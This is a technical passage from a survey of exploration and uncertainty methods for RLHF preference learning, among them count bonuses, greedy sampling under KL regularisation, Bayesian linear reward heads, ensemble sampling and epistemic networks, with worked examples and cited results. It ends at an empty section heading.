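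Unlike a posterior variance, COPO's count bonus falls whenever a response appears, even if the comparison was uninformative, and it contains no covariances. COPO also has no Bayesian head. It trains the language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the model to comparisons without a separate reward model, and adds the count bonus with a weight $\alpha$. For each prompt, COPO generates one new response rather than choosing a pair from a large candidate set. A reward model with 0.4 billion parameters ranks this response alongside two from the UltraFeedback dataset, and COPO trains on the best and worst of the three.

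Bai and colleagues trained two models for three rounds. They compared COPO with online DPO, which has no bonus, and with SELM, which steers the model towards potentially high rewards without using a measure of confidence. The table gives length-corrected win rates in per cent after the third round on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following.

| Method | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
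| Online DPO | 22.2 | 33.2 |
| SELM | 24.3 | 34.7 |
| COPO | 26.9 | 35.5 |

The gain over online DPO is large for Zephyr and modest for Llama. Without the length correction, SELM beats COPO on Llama, 34.8 to 32.9. Changing the weight of the bonus on Llama gave 33.8 for $\alpha = 0.01$, 35.5 for 0.1 and 34.8 for 0.5. With Zephyr, responses grew by about 5% in the last round while the length-corrected win rate fell from 27.2 to 26.9. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages longer text because longer text looks new. The results give some support to optimism in language-model training, but they include no measure of variation between runs and do not test the matrix bonus of a Bayesian head.

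### Greedy sampling under KL regularisation

There is a serious argument that none of these bonuses is necessary. RLHF rarely maximises reward alone. It usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, typically the language model before preference training:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved, and a small $\eta$ means a strong penalty. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that with this objective a learner can use its reward estimate without adjustment and its regret can still grow only as $\log T$.

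Their algorithm draws the first response from the policy that would be optimal if the current reward estimate were correct, and the second from $\pi_0$. It then refits the reward by maximum likelihood. "Greedy" here means only that the estimate has no bonus. The policy is still random, unlike the earlier greedy learner, which got stuck comparing B with C.

The proof assumes that the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and belongs to a known class of functions, which is finite for simplicity. It also assumes that prompts arrive independently and that the learner can compute the optimal policy for each estimate exactly. Regret is the shortfall in $J$, including the penalty, and counts only the policy that writes the first response.

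The optimal policy for any reward function $r$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy gives every response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under $\pi_0$. With $\eta = 1$, no response becomes more than about 2.7 times rarer, however badly the learner underestimates its reward. The randomness of the reference policy therefore guarantees some exploration.

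Next, small errors in the estimated reward reduce $J$ only slightly, because $J$ is flat near its maximum and the loss is proportional to the squared error. Suppose $\pi_0$ splits evenly between two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and $\eta = 1$. Estimating the gap as 0.8 lowers $J$ by 0.004, while estimating it as 0.6 lowers $J$ by about 0.018, roughly four times as much for twice the error. The learner can learn only differences between rewards, so the proof measures errors relative to a response from $\pi_0$, which is another form of the reference-response correction.

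Finally, because the probabilities are bounded, the errors that matter for $J$ are at most $e^{2\eta}$ times the errors on the responses the learner samples. The regret of each round is then proportional to $s^2$, instead of the $s$ in the optimistic argument. For a linear reward, the sum of $s^2$ is of order $d\log T$, so the regret bound has no $\sqrt T$ factor. For general functions, a complexity measure called the eluder dimension replaces $d$. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences that no single reward function can explain.

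Their experiments are small, with random five-entry vectors as prompts, six fixed responses, and a linear reward with 25 unknown weights. With $\eta = 1$ and five repetitions, greedy sampling and optimism converged at very similar rates, although greedy sampling had slightly higher total regret. The optimistic baseline correctly measures its bonus relative to the average features under $\pi_0$. But exploration is hardly a problem with six responses, because even a badly underestimated response keeps being sampled.

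The main weakness is that the constant in the proof, $4\eta e^{2\eta+1}$, grows exponentially with $\eta$. It is about 80 for $\eta = 1$, 13,000 for $\eta = 3$ and 50 billion for $\eta = 10$. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential factor can be avoided. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that greedy sampling is enough under strong regularisation, but that extra exploration gives sharper guarantees as the penalty weakens and the policy becomes more concentrated.

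The greedy guarantee also depends partly on the choice of objective. If $\pi_0$ writes an excellent response once in a million attempts and $\eta = 1$, even the optimal policy writes it at most 2.7 times in a million, so never discovering it barely lowers $J$. A developer who cares about the reward itself would count this as a failure. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) converts the greedy guarantee into one without the KL penalty, assuming that every allowed policy has a KL divergence from $\pi_0$ of at most some finite $D$. The conversion adds at most $D/\eta$ to the regret of each round. Making that small requires a large $\eta$, but the factor $e^{2\eta}$ stops $\eta$ from growing faster than about $\tfrac12\log T$. After a million comparisons, $\eta$ can be only about 7, so the guarantee still allows a loss of about $D/7$ per round.

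Drawing the second response in each pair from $\pi_0$ also makes labels less informative as the trained model improves, because raters prefer that model's responses more and more predictably. Choosing both responses from the current model's candidate set can avoid these lopsided comparisons, but the proof does not cover that selection rule.

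## When the features are high-dimensional, incomplete or retrained

The rules for choosing pairs with a linear head all assume that the reward is a linear function of $\phi(x,y)$ and that $\phi$ stays the same while comparisons come in. But language-model features number in the thousands, change whenever training updates the layers beneath the head, and may lack something that raters care about.

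### Quality differences that the features miss

The posterior covers only the weights of features that exist. Suppose the worked example also included two responses, G and H, both with features $(1, 0)$. They solve the same maths problem, but H contains a sign error that the embedding doesn't capture. Raters notice the error and prefer G 90% of the time. The head estimates a reward of 0.58 for both and, as noted earlier for identical features, assigns no uncertainty to the difference, just as it would for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

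More labels cannot correct this, because every update to the weights is a multiple of $\Sigma z$, which is zero here. Even a thousand choices of G over H would leave the posterior unchanged. A learner that kept showing such pairs would incur regret of half the quality gap, about 1.1, in every round, so its total regret would grow in proportion to $T$. This would not violate the linear guarantees, which apply only when the features capture the reward.

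Exactly identical features are rare. A missing feature can do more damage when it is correlated with a feature the head has. Suppose raters care only about correctness, which adds 2 to the reward, while the features register length but not correctness. Every comparison pairs a correct response with an incorrect one. One of the two is a unit longer, and 80% of the time it is the correct one. The longer response wins 73% of comparisons. With the prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, after 1,000 comparisons the weight on length is 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.07, although length adds nothing to the reward. The head therefore predicts a 73% chance that a padded wrong answer beats a correct answer one unit shorter, when the actual chance is 12%.

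The error also persists after its cause is gone. If the language model learns to pad its responses until length no longer correlates with correctness, another 1,000 comparisons lower the weight only to 0.46, because old and new comparisons count equally. A drift term like the one in Zhou and Biyik's filter would lower it faster.

Ordinary training does little to prevent such gaps. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, point out that a network has no incentive to learn features that are useful for uncertainty far from its training data. For example, a reward model can fit well-formed answers without learning a feature for invented citations, and then lacks one when the language model starts inventing them. Features from pretraining may be safer, since predicting text requires many distinctions that raters' labels don't. A developer can check for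 missing features by sending some low-variance pairs to several raters. If the raters agree with each other but contradict the head's predictions, the features are missing something that affects the raters' preferences.

### More features than comparisons

The covariance matrix for 4,096 features is manageable. It takes up 67 megabytes, and hardware that sustains a trillion operations per second could invert it in about 0.07 seconds. Running a language model with eight billion weights over a 200-token response takes about 3.2 trillion operations, roughly 100,000 times as many as computing the variance of that response's reward.

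Rounding errors cause more trouble. Zahavy and Mannor (2019) write in *Neural Linear Bandits* that linear methods are known to work in practice only up to around 1,000 features, because of numerical issues. The rank-one formula repeatedly subtracts from $\Sigma$, and accumulated errors can eventually make a computed variance negative. Xiang and colleagues instead update a Cholesky factor of the matrix, which makes the computed variance a sum of squares, so it can't be negative.

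The amount of data needed is a harder problem. Each comparison adds precision along one direction, so 1,000 comparisons leave at least 3,096 of the 4,096 directions at their prior variance. A comparison adds at most $0.25\,\|z\|^2$ of precision, so with $\lambda = 1$ and feature differences of length 1, halving the variance in every direction takes at least $4 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}384$ comparisons.

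Whether this matters depends on how the differences are distributed. If they are spread evenly over all directions, 1,000 comparisons reduce the variance of a typical new reward difference only from 1 to about 0.95, so the head behaves almost as it did before the first label. Thompson sampling then picks winners mostly by chance, and maximum-variance selection picks the two responses that are furthest apart in feature space, which at least avoids near-duplicates.

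Language-model features typically vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the variance along the $j$-th most variable direction is proportional to $1/j^2$. The first 12 directions then contain about 95% of the variation. If each of the same 1,000 comparisons is as informative as possible, together they reduce the variance of a typical reward difference to about 0.08. The number of feature dimensions can therefore be a poor guide to how many labels the head needs.

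### Shorter and rescaled features

Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, varied the number of features. They ran LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear rewards, on embeddings of bank customers' messages and of general questions. The algorithm assigned each text to one of 6, 50 or 77 categories and received feedback only on whether its choice was correct. Some of the embeddings were Matryoshka embeddings, which are trained so that the first $k$ numbers can be used as a shorter embedding.

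LinUCB learned very fast on Matryoshka embeddings with 2 to 16 dimensions but levelled off at a low accuracy. With more dimensions, up to 768, it needed more rounds but reached a higher accuracy. Ordinary embeddings showed the same pattern and did better than Matryoshka ones at medium numbers of dimensions. LinUCB on embeddings often matched or beat agents built on language models with seven or eight billion parameters, even though the embedding model specialised in biomedical text.

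The low plateau looks more like the missing-feature problem than an effect of exploration, although Berdica and colleagues describe the number of dimensions as a control on exploration. No amount of exploration recovers a distinction that the short embedding has dropped. The best length may also differ for a preference head, which has one set of weights for all responses, whereas LinUCB keeps separate weights for every category, about 59,000 in total for 77 categories and 768 features. Their practical advice to try LinUCB at several lengths before building anything more expensive still carries over. A developer can fit heads of different lengths to recorded comparisons and keep the shortest one whose held-out accuracy has levelled off.

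The usual way to shorten embeddings without the Matryoshka property is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance. If variances fall as $1/j^2$, 256 components retain 99.8% of the variance, and the covariance matrix shrinks from 67 megabytes to about 260 kilobytes. But a direction with little variance can still matter to raters. If a sign error moves the embedding only slightly, the analysis may discard the one direction that separates G from H, and the head would then no longer represent its uncertainty about that direction.

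A random projection multiplies the features by a fixed random matrix, so it needs no data to construct. With 256 dimensions, it typically preserves squared distances to within about 9%. But if the original features vary evenly in all 4,096 directions, the best linear function of the 256 projected features explains only about 6% of the variance in a linear reward. It explains much more when the variation is concentrated in fewer directions.

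Whitening keeps the number of features but rescales them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. It also subtracts the average feature vector, which removes a constant that can distort optimistic scores. With few labels, however, equalising the variances can slow learning because it turns the concentrated case above into the even one. After 1,000 comparisons, the typical variance is then near 0.95 instead of 0.08. In Bayesian terms, whitening amounts to a prior under which rare kinds of variation matter to raters as much as common ones. That helps if the reward depends on something like the sign error and wastes labels if it doesn't. Partial rescaling is a compromise, and held-out comparisons can show how much of it to use.

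### The posterior after the network changes

When training changes the layers beneath the head, $\hat\theta$ and $\Sigma$ still describe the old features. A network could swap two of its last-layer units, together with their output weights, without changing any reward it computes. In the worked example, A's features would become $(0, 1)$ and B's $(1, 0)$. The stored posterior would then swap their estimates and standard deviations, giving B an estimate of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.55, and A an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Accurate predictions from the network are therefore no evidence that the posterior is still valid.

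If the new features were an invertible linear function of the old ones, $\phi_{\text{new}} = M\phi_{\text{old}}$, the learner could convert the posterior exactly:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = M^{-\top}\hat\theta, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{new}} = M^{-\top}\,\Sigma\,M^{-1}.$$

Real training changes features nonlinearly, so no such $M$ exists in general. Riquelme and colleagues stored all their data and recomputed every feature after each phase of network training. Zahavy and Mannor note that the total computation then grows as $T^2$, compared with $T$ for a method with fixed memory.

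For a language model, whether these recomputations are practical depends on how often they are done. A run of 400 batches with 64 prompts each and 16 candidates per prompt, the sizes in Asghari and colleagues' system, generates 409,600 responses and compares 51,200 of them. Recomputing the features of all compared responses after every batch requires processing about 10.3 million responses, 25 times as many as the run generates. Recomputing them every 40 batches reduces this to about 282,000, but the posterior is out of date in between.

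The learner could instead keep only recent data in a buffer and rebuild the posterior from that. This saves computation, but the precision matrix loses its record of older observations. In Zahavy and Mannor's experiments, regret jumped after each phase of training because the learner explored poor options again.

### Matching old and new uncertainty

Zahavy and Mannor's remedy, likelihood matching, carries the old uncertainty over to the new features. For every observation $j$ in the buffer, the learner computes the reward variance under the old features and looks for a new covariance matrix $A$ that gives the same variance under the new ones:

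$$\min_{A \succeq 0}\ \sum_j \Big(\phi_{\text{new},j}^\top A\,\phi_{\text{new},j} - \phi_{\text{old},j}^\top\Sigma\,\phi_{\text{old},j}\Big)^2.$$

The condition $A \succeq 0$ rules out negative variances. $A$ becomes the covariance of the new prior, and the network's current last-layer weights become its mean. In the swapped example, one buffered observation along each feature would match the two variances to the correct features again, and a third along $(1,1)$ would determine the off-diagonal entry of $A$.

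In the 2019 experiments, solving this problem for 50 features took 10 to 30 seconds on a laptop. In *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) replaced the full solution with a small gradient step on $A$ with each network update, then removed any negative eigenvalues. They compared several ways of handling the precision matrix on 11 datasets, with 10 runs of 5,000 rounds each. Scores are scaled so that 0 means no better than random choice and 1 means the best result of any method on that dataset. The limited-memory methods kept 100 observations per action.

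| Treatment of the precision matrix | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute it from all data | 0.914 | 0.970 |
| Convert it by likelihood matching | 0.917 | 1.000 |
| Keep adding to the old matrix | 0.832 | 0.941 |
| Rebuild it from the buffer alone | 0.588 | 0.686 |

Likelihood matching did as well as full memory on average, but it did worse on some datasets. On one about epileptic seizures, it scored 0.684 against 1.000 for full memory. Keeping the outdated matrix closed about three quarters of the gap between the buffer and likelihood matching, so forgetting was a bigger problem here than drift. Carrying over only the mean did not help, with an average of 0.572.

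The comparison also has two weaknesses. The limited-memory methods updated the network every round, while the full-memory method updated it every 400 rounds, so memory was not the only difference. Also, after every update, the algorithm as Nabati and colleagues write it includes the buffer's observations in the matched prior and then adds them again, so the same observation would count many times and make the posterior too narrow. A benchmark that measures only total reward may not reveal this.

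Zahavy and Mannor's earlier results were more mixed. Matching beat both other limited-memory versions on eight of ten datasets, but on the smartphone-sensor task its reward was 2,660, against 2,852 for the plain buffer and 3,644 for full memory. It also did worse than the plain buffer on Jester, a set of joke ratings, with 9,624 against 11,114. Learning new features did not always help, since an ordinary linear method on the raw inputs beat full-memory neural-linear sampling on five of the ten datasets.

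None of these experiments used comparisons, but the method extends to them if $z$ replaces $\phi$. The matching step needs no labels, so the learner could use any pair of responses to the same prompt, including pairs that no rater saw. The obstacle is the size of the symmetric matrix, which has 1,275 free entries with 50 features and 8.4 million with 4,096. A few hundred matched variances leave nearly all of the 8.4 million entries undetermined, so the result depends mainly on the starting matrix. Removing negative eigenvalues also takes on the order of $d^3$ operations each time.

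A simpler way to avoid drift is to compute the features with a frozen copy of the language model while another copy trains. The posterior then stays valid, but this requires keeping a second model in memory, and the features don't improve.

### A guarantee for changing features

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, prove that a neural-linear method can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, while its network trains. Their algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, chooses one option per round by its upper confidence bound and observes a numerical reward. Its precision matrix is

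$$A_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\phi(x_i; w_{i-1})\,\phi(x_i; w_{i-1})^\top,$$

where $x_i$ is the input for the option chosen in round $i$ and $w_{i-1}$ are the network's weights at that time. The sum mixes features from different versions of the network, and the algorithm never recomputes the old ones.

Every $H$ rounds, the algorithm retrains the network from the same random starting point. The loss compares each past reward with the prediction $\theta_i^\top\phi(x_i; w)$, where $\theta_i$ are the head's weights from round $i$. Training therefore favours new features from which the old heads can still predict those rewards.

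The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in some unknown features. It also relies on the theory of extremely wide networks, in which training barely moves the weights. Old and new features are then nearly the same, so mixing them in one matrix does little harm. Nabati and colleagues tested this in practice by tracking the similarity a network assigns to two fixed inputs. The similarity changed for a significant part of training in all the networks, which had 50 to 1,024 units, although it changed less in the wider ones. The guarantee therefore gives little assurance about a language model whose features change substantially, because it covers the case where features barely drift.

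### Training the features for uncertainty

In all these methods, the network learns features that predict well, and the Bayesian head uses those features as given. Ober and Rasmussen tested whether training the features for the Bayesian model itself helps. In one version, they trained a small network in the ordinary way and then fitted Bayesian linear regression to its last layer. In others, they chose the features that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data after averaging over the head's weights. This objective depends on both the spread of the posterior and the accuracy of the best fit.

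The experiments used standard regression datasets and altered versions with a gap in the training inputs. A model does well on the altered data only if its uncertainty rises inside the gap. With ordinary training, the neural-linear model failed badly on some of these, especially the building energy and naval propulsion datasets. Maximising the marginal likelihood with a single estimate of the noise level did worst. The best version by far also gave the noise level a prior, as in the normal-inverse-gamma model, and tuned the prior's settings by Bayesian optimisation.

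When Ober and Rasmussen replaced the tuned settings with reasonable guesses, each two-layer version predicted significantly worse on at least one dataset. Two rival approximations, mean-field variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout, still gave reasonable results on the standard data without tuning, although they had trouble with gaps in the data. The need for tuning is a problem for a preference learner because it has the fewest comparisons to tune on at the start, when exploration matters most.

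Xiang and colleagues extended joint training to language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices that adjust the model's weights, and fitted a variational Bayesian last layer at the same time. Because the variational bound is tight for numerical scores, this also maximises a marginal likelihood. Ober and Rasmussen's results suggest that maximising a marginal likelihood doesn't by itself produce good uncertainty estimates away from the data.

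For Thompson sampling, the system uses several LoRA models of different sizes and draws from each in proportion to how well it explains the measurements so far. When a new measurement is very improbable under the current models, the system fine-tunes them again on all the data. Otherwise, it updates only the heads and these proportions.

The method reached a cost of about 12.63 by the 20th step on a pest-control planning problem where the goal was to minimize cost. A last-layer Laplace approximation and BLoB, which keeps a distribution over LoRA weights, needed more than 40 steps to do comparably well. A small network with a variational last layer took nearly 120 steps to match the method's final cost. The method used 3.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8.4 for the Laplace version and 16.8 for BLoB.

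In further ablations on a molecule-design task, fine-tuned features beat frozen pretrained ones, and features from a language model with random weights did poorly. But updating only the head between measurements took just a few more steps to reach results comparable to constant fine-tuning. Replacing GPT-2 with the much larger Llama-3.1-8B improved results only marginally. Each experiment had only five repetitions.

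Preference data would be harder to handle. Xiang and colleagues' system measures the objective directly, so each observation is a number for a single option. With comparisons, the variational objective needs the looser logistic bound described earlier, which makes the posterior too narrow. The trigger for fine-tuning would also be less reliable. If raters split three to one, even a perfect model assigns only 25% probability to the observed choice in a quarter of comparisons, so the system would have to average over many labels to detect that the features need retraining. Refitting on all the data takes little compute with about a hundred measurements, but with tens of thousands of comparisons, recomputing every feature again takes a lot of compute.

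## Ensembles and epistemic networks as alternatives to a Bayesian linear head

Unlike a Bayesian linear head, ensembles and epistemic networks do not need a linear reward or fixed features. An ensemble keeps several reward models and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. An epistemic network is a single network with an extra random input, and changing that input changes the reward function. Both can learn by ordinary gradient steps, but neither has a formula, like the one for $\Sigma$, for calculating the size of the uncertainty from the data.

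### Ensemble sampling

In *Ensemble Sampling*, Lu and Van Roy (2017) proposed ensembles as a substitute for Thompson sampling when the posterior is too hard to compute. The learner draws $M$ models from the prior. For each decision, it picks one member at random and chooses the best option under that member. After each observation, it updates each member on a copy of the observation with fresh random noise added. For double Thompson sampling, the learner picks a member separately for each of the two responses.

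With linear rewards and numerical scores, this imitation of a posterior can be exact. Member $j$ starts from a prior draw $\theta_{0j} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda^{-1}I)$, adds noise $w_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\tau^2)$ to each score $R_i$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{\tau^2}\sum_i\big(R_i + w_{ij} - \theta^\top\phi_i\big)^2 + \lambda\|\theta-\theta_{0j}\|^2.$$

The solution is

$$\theta_j = \Sigma\Big(\lambda\theta_{0j} + \frac{1}{\tau^2}\sum_i (R_i + w_{ij})\,\phi_i\Big),$$

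where $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance from the regression formula. The random terms average zero, so the mean of $\theta_j$ is the posterior mean. The covariance of the bracket is $\lambda I + \frac{1}{\tau^2}\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top$, which is $\Sigma^{-1}$, so the covariance of $\theta_j$ is $\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Sigma = \Sigma$. Each member is therefore an exact draw from the posterior.

Lu and Van Roy point out that this holds only if the sequence of options does not depend on the ensemble. When the ensemble chooses the options, each member's noise affects the data all members receive later. Given those data, the noise no longer has its original distribution.

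The learner also keeps reusing the same members, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling makes a new draw every time. In the worked example, candidate D is best in 9% of posterior draws. There is a 39% chance that none of ten independent draws favours D, and the learner then cannot select D until updates have changed the members.

### Two sources of disagreement

The covariance of the members splits into a part from the random starting points and a part from the noise on the scores:

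$$\Sigma = \underbrace{\lambda\Sigma^2}_{\text{random starts}} + \underbrace{\Sigma - \lambda\Sigma^2}_{\text{noisy scores}}.$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and raters give ten scores, each with noise variance 4, to responses with features $(1,0)$. The posterior variance of the first weight is $1/3.5 = 0.286$. The random starts contribute 0.082 of this, and the noisy scores contribute 0.204. The second weight has variance 1, all from the random starts.

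If the designer leaves out the random starts and pulls every member towards zero, the second weight is exactly zero in every member because there is no data on it. The learner would then have no reason to try candidate B. If the designer leaves out the noise instead, the second weight keeps its full variance, but the variance of the first is less than a third of what it should be.

Members can also use noisy labels for comparisons. Each member fits $c_i + w_{ij}$ instead of $c_i$, so a win might count as 1.3 for one member and 0.6 for another. If the noise has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, the spread of the members matches the Laplace covariance to first order. The language-model systems of Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. use the same labels for every member. The linear calculation suggests that such ensembles become overconfident where they have a lot of data, although early stopping or random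 batches may leave some extra spread.

### How large an ensemble must be

Lu and Van Roy gave a bound that requires the number of ensemble members to grow with the number of options but only logarithmically with time. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, report that the proof is incorrect. They prove that, for linear rewards, about $d\log T$ members are enough for regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, the known worst-case rate for Thompson sampling. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) had required the same number of members, but its regret bound was larger by a factor of $d$.

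Janz and colleagues also show that regret can grow in proportion to $T$ when the ensemble has $d/2$ members or fewer. In their example, the learner can choose any feature vector of length at most 1, so the best choice under a member points in the same direction as that member's weights. The first choice therefore lies in the space spanned by the $M$ starting vectors, and no later update leaves that space. If $M \le d/2$, at least half of the squared length of some true weight vector lies outside it on average, and the learner loses at least 29% of the best possible reward in every round. With ten members and 4,096 features, the learner could earn only about 5% of that reward.

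This extreme case does not apply directly to language models, because the language model generates the candidates and their features can point outside that space. Each comparison can then add noise in a new direction.

*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) reduces the sufficient number of ensemble members to about $d\log d + d\log\log T$. Its algorithm replaces the members' accumulated noise with new draws whenever the precision in some direction has grown by a set factor. In a simulation with 30 features and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm with 178 members had regret comparable to that of Janz and colleagues' method with 553, and ran about 30% faster. With 4,096 features and the same number of rounds, the new formula gives about 43,000 members and the earlier one about 75,000, ignoring constants.

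These numbers make ensembles unattractive for a plain linear head. An ensemble of 4,096 linear heads contains as many numbers as the full covariance matrix. The refresh step also draws new members using the precision matrix that a Bayesian head stores, so the algorithm has to store both that matrix and the members. Lu and Van Roy themselves call ensembles unwarranted in the linear case, where Thompson sampling is efficient.

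There is less theory for comparisons. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2025) covers logistic models with noisy labels of the kind described above. Its regret bound is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T + d^4$, and the second term is about $3\times10^{14}$ for 4,096 features. The paper also extends the method to neural networks. In both cases it assumes that the learner chooses from the same finite set of options in every round, which rules out freshly written responses.

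### Fixed random functions as priors

Random starting weights ensure disagreement less reliably in neural networks than in the linear formula. Networks with different starting weights may still give similar outputs far from the data, particularly if regularisation pulls all their weights towards zero. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Li, 2023) criticises conventional ensembles for lacking an explicit prior.

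Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each member a second network with random weights that never change. The member's output is the sum

$$r_j(x,y) = f_j(x,y) + p_j(x,y),$$

where training adjusts only $f_j$. Where there are data, $f_j$ learns to offset $p_j$ so that the sum fits the labels. Elsewhere, nothing makes $f_j$ cancel $p_j$, and the different prior functions keep the members apart. In the linear case, this is equivalent to pulling each member towards its own random start. Dwaracherla and colleagues apply that version to neural networks, by regularising each head towards its initial weights.

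*The Neural Testbed* (2021), which benchmarks uncertainty estimates on synthetic classification problems, found that prior functions were crucial for improving on ordinary ensembles. Its prior functions came from the same process that generated the data, so they were unusually good. Nobody can do this for human preferences, so the scale of the prior outputs becomes a setting to tune. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried 0.1, 1 and 10. The ensemble members hardly disagree at the start if the scale is too small, and they predict near-certain but contradictory choices for almost every pair if it is too large.

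### The epinet, step by step

An ensemble of $M$ members offers only $M$ different reward functions. *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) lists this as one of two drawbacks of deep ensembles, the other being their cost. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, address both with the epinet, a small network that attaches to an existing one. For a reward model it would work like this:

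1. The base network computes a reward estimate $m(x,y)$ and the features $\phi(x,y)$.
2. The learner draws a random index $\zeta$, a vector of $k$ independent standard normal numbers.
3. A small trainable network $g$ takes $\phi$ and $\zeta$ as input and outputs $k$ numbers. The inner product of these numbers with $\zeta$ is the trainable part of the epinet's output.
4. A fixed prior part adds more variation. One version uses $k$ small networks $p_1,\dots,p_k$ with random weights, multiplies each output by the matching entry of $\zeta$, and scales the sum by a constant $\alpha$.
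5. The reward is the sum of the three parts:

$$r(x,y\mid\zeta) = m(x,y) + g(\phi,\zeta)^\top\zeta + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^k \zeta_i\,p_i(\phi).$$

Training draws many values of $\zeta$ and reduces the usual loss for each. The trainable part learns to cancel the prior part where there is data, as in an ensemble. The epinet's gradients do not flow back into the features. Osband and colleagues found that blocking them gave more reliable results on new data.

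Each new Thompson draw requires rerunning only the epinet, because the base network's outputs do not depend on $\zeta$. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) averages each prediction over 1,000 indices.

If every part is linear, the epinet is a Bayesian head with a compressed covariance. Let $g(\phi,\zeta) = H\phi$ and let the fixed networks be the rows of a matrix $P$. Each $\zeta$ then adds $(H+\alpha P)^\top\zeta$ to the estimated weights, whose covariance is

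$$(H+\alpha P)^\top(H+\alpha P).$$

This matrix has rank at most $k$. Osband and colleagues prove that, for numerical scores with suitable added noise, the trained linear epinet approaches the exact posterior as $k$ grows, a result they call a sanity check. With $k = 30$, the random prior creates accidental correlations between unrelated weights, typically about 0.18, so data about one feature can mislead the learner about another.

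Osband and colleagues tested a nonlinear epinet with a 30-number index and one hidden layer of 50 units on ImageNet. On the joint loss explained below, one network with an epinet did better than an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, and it had fewer weights than two of those networks combined. Adding the epinet hardly changed the ordinary predictions. The epinet also did better than SNGP, which puts an approximate Gaussian process on the last layer and so resembles a Bayesian head. However, ImageNet labels are nearly noise-free, and the ensemble had no prior functions. When labels are noisy, Osband and colleagues recommend randomly dropping different observations for different values of $\zeta$, which would matter for labels from raters.

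The form of the prior also matters. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025) compared epinets with a last-layer ensemble in GFlowNets, models that build objects step by step and are trained to sample each one with probability proportional to its reward. On an 8 × 8 grid, epinets learned the target distribution much better than the ensemble. On a 16 × 16 grid with a limited budget, the standard epinet did about as poorly as a model with no uncertainty estimates. A variant that picked one prior network at random, instead of summing them all, found all four high-reward regions.

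### Joint predictions

Ordinary log loss scores one prediction at a time, so it can miss the part of a model's uncertainty that matters for choosing pairs. Suppose a prompt has a plain response with known reward and two others that rely on the same unfamiliar source. Raters are equally likely to trust or distrust the source. If they trust it, both responses have a reward 2.2 higher than the plain one, and if they distrust it, both have a reward 2.2 lower.

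One model represents this correctly. Another treats the two rewards as independent, each with an even chance of being 2.2 above or below. Both models give each response a 50% chance of beating the plain one, so their ordinary log losses are the same. Their predictions for the two comparisons together differ:

| Outcome against the plain response | Rewards move together | Rewards independent |
|---|---|---|
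| Both win | 41% | 25% |
| Only the first wins | 9% | 25% |
| Only the second wins | 9% | 25% |
| Both lose | 41% | 25% |

If the first response wins, the correct model raises the second's chance of winning to 82%, while the other model leaves it at 50%. Thompson sampling would rank the plain response first half the time under the correct model, but only a quarter of the time under the other. The other model would also treat a comparison between the two unfamiliar responses as informative, although their rewards are equal.

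The joint log loss detects the difference. For comparisons with outcomes $c_1,\dots,c_n$, it is

$$-\ln\,\mathbb{E}_\zeta\Big(\prod_{i=1}^n P(c_i\mid\zeta)\Big),$$

where the average runs over ensemble members, index values or posterior draws. In the example, the expected joint loss is 1.16 for the correct model and 1.39 for the other. Osband and colleagues prove that a model can have a low ordinary loss and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a low joint loss guarantees near-optimal decisions.

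Randomly chosen comparisons are often barely related, so a test may need very many of them to reveal such differences. Osband and colleagues instead use dyadic sampling, which draws two inputs and repeats them. Repeating a comparison also distinguishes uncertainty about the reward from rater noise. If a response's reward is equally likely to be 2.2 above or below the plain response's, its chance of winning twice is 41%, compared with 25% if raters split evenly.

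Dwaracherla and colleagues trained a single reward model and a ten-member ensemble on 40,000 comparisons each. Their ordinary losses were similar, but the ensemble had a much lower dyadic joint loss. This shows that disagreement among its members is informative, but a single reward model is a weak baseline because it must treat all outcomes as independent. A fairer test for a Bayesian head would compute its joint loss from draws of $\theta$ and compare it with an ensemble's on the same comparisons.

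### Parameters and computation

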